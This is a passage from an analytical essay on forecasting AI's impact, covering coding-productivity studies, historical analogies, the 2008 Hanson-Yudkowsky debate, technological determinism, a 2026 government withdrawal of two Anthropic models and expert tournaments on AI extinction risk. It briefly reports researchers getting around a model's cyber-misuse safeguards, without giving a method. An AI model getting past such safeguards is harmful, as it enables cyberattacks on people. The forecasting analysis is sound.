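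The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and submitted 2.5 times as many sets of changes for review. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues think people became the bottleneck because they still had to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If AI's code and human review have equal weight at some stage, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even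 an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

Customers may be a further bottleneck. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store, but less in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not increase in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are bad or people need time to find the good ones.

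This is strong evidence that gains on a task can greatly overstate gains in output, but it doesn't show that the gap will last. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and the agents added more. Each generation of tools has taken over a later step in the process, and a system that reviewed code as well as a senior engineer would remove one of the bottlenecks. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point to the gap between 180% and 30%, but a 30% increase in releases is large by the standards of most technologies, and their opponents can point out that it came within about four years of the first widely used tool.

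### What the electric motor can and can't show

The history of the electric motor shows that a clearly better technology can be on sale for decades before it does much for productivity. Today's weak productivity figures therefore don't show that AI will never matter to the economy. Rapid adoption doesn't show that a surge is about to begin either, since factories had installed millions of horsepower of electric motors by 1909 with little gain in productivity.

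The history of factory electrification can't show how long AI will take to raise productivity. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge in American productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year, stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had new reasons to use labour efficiently, just as cheap power and easy investment made it possible to rebuild their factories. Devine also mentions the rise of large companies run by professional managers. Without the war, the surge might have come at a different time.

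Some causes of the delay have no close equivalent in AI. Software doesn't need a single-storey building, and a firm can replace one model with another in a day. Other causes also apply to AI, such as the cost of abandoning procedures that still work. The comparison is weakest for strong AGI, because a motor could turn a lathe but couldn't work out where the lathe should stand, and strong AGI could do both.

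New firms offer a test of how far the comparison holds. If old organisations are the main obstacle, as old buildings were, companies founded around AI should soon produce far more per worker than their established rivals and take business from them. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, but that doesn't show that they produce more. The app stores are an early sign against fast change, because independent developers have no old organisation to rebuild, yet the extra apps have attracted no extra use. But people have limited time for apps, so accounting or insurance would be a fairer test. Customers there would welcome the same service at a lower price, and a newcomer with very low costs should grow quickly unless regulation or a lack of trust holds it back.

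## Which past cases AI resembles

People who compare AI with electricity treat it as a general-purpose technology, but AI also belongs to other sets of past cases. Armies use it, so it can count as a weapon. Many people expect it to overturn society, so it can also be grouped with the upheavals people expected in the past, most of which never came. If companies build machines more capable than people, the closest precedent may be the arrival of humans among other species. Each set supports a different forecast, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them, which is known as the reference-class problem.

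### One question, four forecasts

Suppose four people ask whether AI will transform the world quickly by the standards of its time. Each picks a reference class, or set of past cases to compare AI with, and counts how many of those cases transformed the world quickly. Each then turns the count into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the successes and two to the total before dividing. This prevents a short record from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. The counts in the table are made up.

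| Reference class | Cases | Quick transformations | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a sudden new age | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| General-purpose technologies | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Major new weapons | 10 | 2 | 25% |
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | 1 | 1 | 67% |

All four have done the arithmetic correctly. The longest list isn't necessarily the best, because a religious prophecy and an AI forecast may have nothing in common except the claim that everything is about to change. The count also depends on who compiles the list. A fair list would include successful predictions as well as failed ones, such as those of people who expected a pandemic in early March 2020. The arrival of humans resembles AI in that it involved a new kind of intelligence, but one case can't show what usually happens, and "quickly" in that case means over many thousands of years.

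A forecaster can also weigh several classes together, as Tom Davidson did for AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave the most weight to ambitious goals in science and engineering, which researchers often reach within a few decades. He therefore thought AGI had at least a 5% chance of being developed in the first 50 years of effort, which implied at least 1% by 2036 and at least 7% by 2100. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*. Weighing several classes makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them, but Davidson still had to choose the classes and the weights.

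### The 2008 debate

The clearest early dispute over how to choose past cases to compare with AI was between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Earlier that year, Hanson had argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machine intelligence could cause the next in a series of jumps in economic growth he had identified in history, after which the economy would double in size every week to every month.

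Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, objected that Hanson was extending a pattern without asking what had caused it. He accepted that past cases are often the best guide. A student who always finishes essays a day before the deadline will probably do so again, whatever they plan this time, because the same causes are at work. But if the causes change, people will only argue about which cases are similar. Yudkowsky thought it was best then to take a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose conclusions where the evidence clearly favours one side.

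His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He accepted extending the trend from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times faster took over the work, he argued, progress ought to speed up. He wouldn't predict by how much, or whether growth would stay exponential.

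Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. People need to know a hammer's weight and volume to judge how hard it is to carry, and its texture and colour to judge whether it would look good on a wall. So a similarity's usefulness depends on the purpose, and no similarity is deep or shallow in itself. He argued that ideas from the study of economic growth were useful for predicting the effects of machine minds, and that thousands of researchers had tested those ideas over decades. Yudkowsky had worked out his own abstractions, which few other people had tried.

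Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had nearly assumed his conclusion by putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class. He noted that someone could predict hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because they know what it does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. He thought people could likewise reason about something unprecedented if they understood its parts. The only event he would compare with self-improving AI was the origin of life, and only for its size. Before life, nothing built on its own successes. A long-lasting star, for example, didn't make the next star last longer. Nobody could have used earlier trends to predict what happened once molecules began to copy themselves.

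Hanson and Yudkowsky differed more in their methods than in their conclusions. In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson noted that both of them thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would probably arrive within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written program might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson also gave a chance of a quarter to a half that his series of growth jumps wouldn't continue roughly as before. Both methods led to bold forecasts, since even the economy Hanson expected, one that doubles every month, would be a break in history by anyone's standard.

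Yudkowsky was right that a reference class needs a causal justification, so farming and AI belong together only if they speed up growth for similar reasons. But causal stories also need testing, as Hanson argued, since a clever person can invent one for almost any future. His remedy, as summarized by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, was to avoid abstractions that deal only with distant things and to make sure any abstraction is useful nearby first. This is sound advice, but sometimes there are few nearby cases to test. An observer who had seen every animal except humans, for example, would have had little chance to test a theory of writing or trade.

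The dispute over method soon stalled. A comment under *The Weak Inside View* reads, "I don't know how to prosecute this disagreement any further". Later events haven't settled it either. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed hand-written programs and computer copies of human brains, but companies built today's leading systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, gives Hanson a slight lead. Those predictions were incidental to the debate, so the result is weak evidence about which method works better for forecasting superintelligence.

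### How often technology leaps

Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied on a few enormous events. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined more ordinary technologies and measured how often progress had jumped.

AI Impacts began its study of sudden technological progress with about 90 suggestions from friends, social media and a public offer of rewards, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have made sudden jumps, and kept those for which they could find data. This left 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

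The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it was. Suppose a technology improves by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out. Whether a trend was clear enough was a matter of judgement.

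Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and, most famously, the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI's record was smoother. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Image recognition didn't either in 2012, when AlexNet, a celebrated neural network, won a major contest.

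Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. They also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that came with a jump. If that pattern is real, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

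The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers found their cases by looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which is closer to a random sample. Twelve of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big jump. The post assumes that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives roughly 10%. These figures rest mostly on one person's reading of Wikipedia. A researcher on the AI Impacts project also objected that some of the 50 categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they would probably contain a jump even if jumps were rare.

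The chance of seeing a jump in AI progress also depends on how many measures are counted. AI Impacts found an average of one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, any particular measure of AI has about a 1% chance of jumping in the next decade, but someone who follows 100 independent measures should expect about one jump per decade. To use this base rate, a forecaster therefore has to specify which measures matter before one of them jumps.

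A leap in a technology doesn't always produce a leap in its effects. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend for deaths from syphilis in the US. In the comments on the Wikipedia-based study, one reader argued that almost any development looks continuous to someone who digs up enough old data, and suggested asking how European ships looked to the Aztecs, who hadn't watched them improve. This is a good objection to using smooth charts as reassurance, because AI could improve steadily on every benchmark and still surprise a government that wasn't following them.

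The study gives some support to people who expect AI's measured abilities to keep improving without sudden leaps. It can't show how often a technology transforms society, because the researchers didn't count that.

### Workers and horses

In the dispute over jobs, the usual comparison is with earlier automation, which Thompson lists as normal for a new technology. The internal combustion engine destroyed much farm work, but people found other work and the economy grew. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief instead compared workers to the horses that the same engine replaced. The number of horses and mules in the US fell from more than 20 million in 1900 to about 3 million by 1960.

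The comparisons with farm workers and with horses both describe the engine's effects accurately. Farm workers could move to factories and offices, where employers needed hands, eyes and judgement that engines lacked. Horses were useful mainly for their strength, which engines provided more cheaply. People who expect AI to create enough new jobs assume there will always be plenty of valuable work that people can do more cheaply than machines, or that customers want a person to do. People who cite the horse assume machines will take over nearly all such work, including any new work people invent.

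Economists often argue that people will keep a comparative advantage. Even if AI can do everything better, it makes sense to use scarce AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts in 1950, but in most places their work no longer paid for their feed. Likewise, if an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that, though a shortage of chips could keep the price of AI higher for a while.

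The horse comparison also has a clear weakness, because people, unlike horses, can own machines, buy goods and vote. They could therefore become richer even if their labour lost its value, provided they owned or taxed the machines. This makes the comparison a stronger warning about wages than about living standards.

Employment figures from 2026 don't yet favour either comparison. In May, Thompson noted that US unemployment was below 5% and that the number and pay of radiologists, who once seemed easy to replace, were rising. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still couldn't fully do any job that existed in 2022. But the number of horses in America also rose for decades after the first railways, because trains brought more goods to stations and horses had to haul them from there. Demand for workers can likewise grow while machines do part of a job, then collapse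 when the machines can do the rest.

### Whether "AI is different" can lose an argument

People who prefer the horse comparison have to claim that AI differs from earlier machines. A blog essay, *But AI is Different*, objects that this claim can be used to dismiss any contrary evidence. If a skeptic points out that rulers have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, its defenders reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any rebel. If the skeptic adds that no company has fired its programmers to buy more chips, they reply that a better system will overcome whatever limits AI today.

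The essayist describes three ways believers make the claim impossible to refute. They place superintelligence outside every set of past cases, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way they need. The essayist calls the premise philosophical and thinks it explains why well-informed people's estimates of the risk from AI range from 1% to 50%.

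The essayist describes some arguments fairly, but not the claim itself. People could once only speculate about whether AI can speed up AI research, but METR has now measured something close to it inside Anthropic. If METR had found no acceleration in 2026, people who expect a feedback loop would have had to explain why. The essayist's point is strongest against believers who describe only the finished superintelligence and make no predictions about the systems before it.

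The essayist also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. But working out how much each of many causes contributed can be harder than predicting a single outcome. A doctor may be confident that a patient with several serious illnesses will die within ten years, yet be unable to say afterwards which illness mattered most.

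The objection applies to skeptics too. In a reply under the essay, an AI agent that disclosed its own stake argues that it is just as hard to justify putting AI in a reference class as taking it out of one. Skeptics can always find an earlier technology that alarmed people, and believers can always find a way that AI differs from it. The agent concludes that both sides should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution. The first conclusion follows, but the second also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and what people would give up by being cautious.

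### When a mechanism is a good reason to leave the class

Another reader of the essay replied that AI has a much clearer mechanism for automating all mental work than electricity, television or the telephone had. A mechanism can be a good reason to set a precedent aside. If people found new jobs in the past because machines couldn't think, a machine that can think removes that cause.

Anyone can claim to be an exception. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky that preceded the debate with Hanson, one character worries that every software project manager will say their project is unlike all the others. The other character answers that such managers "are fools and nothing can be done about it". That answer doesn't help anyone judge whether an AI forecaster is making the same mistake.

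Two of the jumps that Grace describes show that predictions based on a theory of causes can fail or succeed. In 1957, physicists developed a theory of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, that became widely respected. They took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243°C), but 30 years later researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin. Before the atomic bomb, anyone who extended the trend in explosives would have expected something slightly better than TNT, but physicists who understood nuclear fission correctly expected something vastly more powerful. They also tested the most important step in advance by producing a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942.

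The intercontinental missile is an even better model, because people could have predicted the jump in speed from public trends. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start very fast to travel far. To cross the Atlantic it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots, many times faster than any bomber of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than planes. Grace points out that an observer could therefore have forecast that the speed of transatlantic attack would leap once rockets had the range. The forecast would have rested on a known cause and a measurable threshold, and people could have tested it against each new rocket.

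The argument about jobs could take the same form. Economists could record how long it takes, after a new kind of work appears, for AI to do it as well as people for less money. This delay matters if people moved to new work in the past because machines were slow to follow. A delay that stays at several decades would support the comparison with earlier automation. If it shrinks to a year or two across many occupations, retraining will no longer pay, and the horse will be the better comparison, except for work where customers insist on a person.

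The claim that intelligence removes obstacles needs a similar test. Its supporters would have to name an obstacle in advance and say which ability should remove it. Human review of AI-written code, the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues suspected, is a good candidate. AI systems may learn to do that review well. If software releases still hardly rise after that, the obstacle was something other than a lack of intelligence. If releases catch up with the code, supporters will have a tested case to cite when others predict that a bottleneck will hold.

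## Whether technology follows its own path or people steer it

Forecasts based on past cases assume that people will deal with AI much as they dealt with earlier technologies. Technological determinists go further, claiming that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. If they are right, forecasters can largely ignore what voters and governments want; otherwise, any forecast of AI's effects is partly a forecast of what people will decide.

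### What determinists claim

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) split this idea into two claims, that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each one imposes a certain kind of society.

The economist Heilbroner argued that technology develops in a fixed order. As evidence, he pointed out that several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. He also thought that technology seldom advances in leaps, and that scientists can roughly predict what it will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He thought the order depends on what people know and what they can make. For example, Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in ancient times, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, which nobody could make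 without a metalworking industry.

This is a good argument that some technologies can't come early, but a weaker argument that they are inevitable. If five inventors have the same idea in the same year, the idea was within reach, but companies and governments may still decide not to use it. AI Impacts' list of sudden jumps also suggests that Heilbroner overstated how smooth progress is, although even the atomic bomb could come only after nuclear physics.

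Heilbroner was more cautious about the claim that machines impose a kind of society. Steam-powered factories needed workers who came to one place at fixed hours, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran similar factories under socialism, so he thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but wouldn't say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge.

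He called this "soft determinism" and thought it applied mainly to a particular period, when markets spread new machines quickly and governments had few ways to control them. In his view, people could make determinism less true by building better institutions.

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted Heilbroner's essay alongside one by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who separated three claims that people call determinism:

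- A society treats efficiency as its highest goal and stops asking whether a technology is right or wanted.
- The laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.
- People make real choices, but the effects of technology keep surprising them, so nobody controls the result.

Bimber thought only the claim about laws of nature should be called technological determinism, because a society that puts efficiency first could change its priorities, and effects that nobody expected were not necessarily inevitable.

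### How people shape technology

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that the development of a technology depends on whose problems engineers try to solve. Their best-known example is the bicycle, which in the 1870s usually had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men enjoyed the risk of riding it, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous. Some engineers worked on speed and others on safety, and for years it wasn't clear what a normal bicycle would look like. According to *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, models of innovation such as Pinch and Bijker's show that it doesn't run in a straight line from theory to application to use.

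The same case also shows the limits of choice. John Dunlop designed his air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists saw no need for it. They changed their minds when riders with air tyres began to win races. No social group had decided that air tyres would be faster, and once some racers used them, the others had to switch or lose races.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply the idea of social choice to whole economies in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They argue that researchers and companies could use the same money to build either machines that replace workers or tools that make workers more useful, and that a small group of powerful people usually makes this choice. They think the American tax system encourages too much automation by favouring equipment over labour. They also cite renewable energy, where public pressure and subsidies helped make a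 different technology cheap. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s.

Their claim is narrower than it may sound, because a government could push companies towards AI that helps nurses and electricians without being able to stop AI from becoming more capable. If AI eventually does everything better than people, the distinction between helping workers and replacing them may also be hard to maintain.

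Steering technology also takes foresight, because someone has to find two paths that would both work and predict where each would lead. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Knowing even one workable next step is worth a lot of money, so others have probably started on it already. Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate how viable paths that were abandoned had been.

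### How competition removes choices

Dafoe argued in 2015 that competition explains much of what determinists noticed, without treating technology as a force with its own will. Opponents of determinism often say that technology only opens a door and people can decide whether to go through, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals must adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group.

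Dafoe's main example is Japan, which was free to refuse modern weapons only until a stronger country objected. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the country largely gave up firearms. Dafoe says the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until people forgot how. Historians describe a less complete retreat, since villagers kept many guns to drive animals off their crops. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon and demanded trade. Japan had a revolution within 15 years and then industrialised rapidly.

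Dafoe thinks the scale of a study influences its conclusion. Scholars who examine particular decisions tend to find that people's choices mattered, while those who examine centuries tend to find patterns that hold regardless of what individuals chose. Both can be right about AI, since a few companies and governments may decide whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2035, even if competition makes it very likely that somebody builds it eventually. Most of the AI dispute is about the next ten or twenty years, when individual decisions still matter a great deal.

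The theory is easy to abuse in hindsight, because once a technology has spread, anyone can say it must have given its users an advantage. To make a prediction, one has to estimate the advantage beforehand, and for AI that estimate is part of what experts dispute. Governments will find it very hard to hold back if whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power. But Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more by spreading a technology widely than by inventing it first, and if he is right, a country that waits a few years loses much less.

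### Where the AI camps stand

Hardly anyone in the AI dispute believes that the laws of nature allow only one future, though Kurzweil comes closest. Mustafa Suleyman also thinks the coming wave of technology is almost impossible to stop, but he often gives ordinary reasons. According to Fisher and Severini, these include demand, the cost of production, and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. Yet he spends much of his book pleading for AI and synthetic biology to be contained, which would be pointless if containment were impossible.

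Vernor Vinge argued that people would do anything to be first, an argument Fisher and Severini call the "competition explosion". It is close to Dafoe's theory. It assumes only that rivals expect a large prize, not that technological progress follows a law. It would fail if the rivals could make a deal and check that everyone kept it.

Anyone who calls for a halt to AI development must believe that people can steer it. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass top human experts very soon, and still want governments to slow its development. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading company slows down. So someone can believe that AI is about to transform the world without believing that this is inevitable.

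Narayanan and Kapoor say that rejecting technological determinism is a core premise of their original essay. They argue that a powerful technology's effects come from its interaction with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. For example, AI companions and flattering chatbots caused harm that surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people expected had not materialised by September 2025.

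These examples show that AI's effects are hard to predict, but not that people control them. They fit Bimber's picture of a society that keeps being surprised by its own inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that institutions can respond as problems appear. That is plausible for flattering chatbots, which companies can retrain, but less reassuring for a harm that spreads faster than institutions can react.

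Their forecast also relies on a pattern that people seem unable to change much. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, although many firms and governments want it to spread faster. If people could steer technology easily, they could presumably speed up its adoption too.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about AI can also influence the decisions it predicts. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI creates pressure to build it first. A company that expects AGI soon, and expects the winner to take most of the profit, has good reason to spend more on research. Its rivals see the spending and increase their own. If this spending brings AGI closer, the belief has helped cause the outcome it predicted.

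Moore's law is the usual precedent. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chipmakers came to treat the prediction as a schedule. From the 1990s they published shared roadmaps so that suppliers would have machines and materials ready for each new generation of chips. A firm that planned for slower progress could expect to fall behind. Bloom and colleagues' finding that each doubling took more researchers fits this account, because the trend lasted only as long as firms kept paying more to continue it.

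But belief and money weren't enough by themselves. In the early 2000s the same industry planned for processors running at 10 gigahertz or more by about 2010, but the chips got too hot and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz. AI had a similar disappointment after 1982, when Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. Despite this race, nobody built the machines the planners had hoped for.

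Fisher and Severini's mechanism is therefore plausible, but they don't estimate how strong it is. AI companies also buy chips because customers pay for today's models, and they would buy many of those chips even if they didn't believe in AGI.

If forecasts influence AI investment even modestly, they become hard to score. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 10% if investors are cautious and 60% if they spend heavily, and that they spend heavily if leading forecasters put the chance at 50% or more and stay cautious otherwise. A forecast of 10% would then be accurate because it keeps investors cautious, and a forecast of 60% would be accurate because it leads them to spend. If AGI arrived in 2034, that wouldn't show that a skeptic who had said 10% misunderstood the technology, because the skeptic may only have misjudged the investors.

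Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The same fear led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, so it would be misleading to say he was simply wrong. But the smaller number alone doesn't show that his warning worked, since anyone whose prediction failed could claim the same.

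Forecasters can reduce the problem by saying what they assume people will do. Lifland and colleagues, for example, say their forecast for 2027 assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments do slow AI down, though, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. Claims about causes are easier to test. How much progress a given amount of research produces doesn't depend much on why a company paid for it, so a self-fulfilling belief in AGI would distort forecast dates far more than it would distort estimates of λ and φ.

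### When people have held back

If Dafoe is right, restraint should last longest where a technology gives nobody much of an advantage. Human cloning fits this prediction, because a country that bans it gives up almost nothing in trade or war. Many countries banned the cloning of babies after scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child.

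Biological weapons show how restraint can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them and then secretly built up a programme with tens of thousands of staff. The treaty had no inspection system, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

Nuclear weapons are harder for the theory to explain. They give a country an obvious military advantage, yet several rich countries that could build them, such as Germany and Japan, have not. Inspectors can look for the large plants that produce bomb material, and American protection has given allies less reason to want their own weapons. Governments can therefore sometimes weaken the pressure to compete. But the countries that already had the weapons kept them, so the treaty has limited the number of nuclear powers without eliminating the weapons.

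AI shares something with each of the two weapons. Companies train the most advanced models in huge data centres, which are difficult to hide, but a finished model is as easy to copy as any other file. AI is also far more useful in everyday business than a bomb or a virus, so a ban would mean giving up more. These few famous cases can't show how often attempts to halt a technology succeed, but they suggest that success would depend heavily on whether rivals could check on one another.

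### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take an advanced AI model off the market in hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

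The government acted after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that it is far from clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

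The restrictions lasted 19 days. In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and by 1 July both models were available to their usual users again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

The episode counts against the strongest claim of inevitability, that nobody can stop the spread of a powerful AI system. It happened even though the administration had worried about losing its lead over China and had just issued an order ruling out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But Fable was easy to restrict because it ran on computers under one American company's control. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the numbers needed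 to run a copy, the government could not have recalled them with a letter.

It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people can intervene when a company deploys a model. It offers much less evidence about whether they can halt development, because the order restricted who could use two finished models and didn't tell Anthropic to stop training new ones. In *AI 2027*, the decisive step is a company's use of AI for its own research, which can continue while the public has no access. The order may have slowed some of such work at Anthropic by barring foreign employees, but 19 days is too short to see an effect.

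The quick reversal could mean that competition defeated the attempt at restraint. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a fast settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. But officials may have decided that the models were safe enough. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not yet clear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. A year-long ban during which Chinese companies took Anthropic's customers would have been a much better test of Dafoe's theory.

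The government kept control even when it restored the models. Stratfor reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group the government had vetted. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October, so outsiders couldn't even tell which models it covered.

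## What happened when experts tried to settle it

Officials deciding whether to restrict an AI model would have an easier decision if forecasters agreed about where the technology is heading. Since 2022, researchers have tried several times to bring forecasters closer to agreement, mostly by having people who disagree argue at length and write down predictions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months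 of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the follow-up project, the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. The two groups' forecasts for the near future were much closer. Experts expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035.

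The tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. People who did this well tended to see less danger. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did best put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps people who understand both sides conclude that the risk is low. But people with typical forecasts can also predict others' forecasts well by assuming that others agree with them, while someone whose forecast is 32% will predict badly by assuming the same.

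Scott Alexander had a different complaint. He suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at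 least a million years.

The skeptics began by reading a long series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Everyone then argued on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with an opponent, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
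|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
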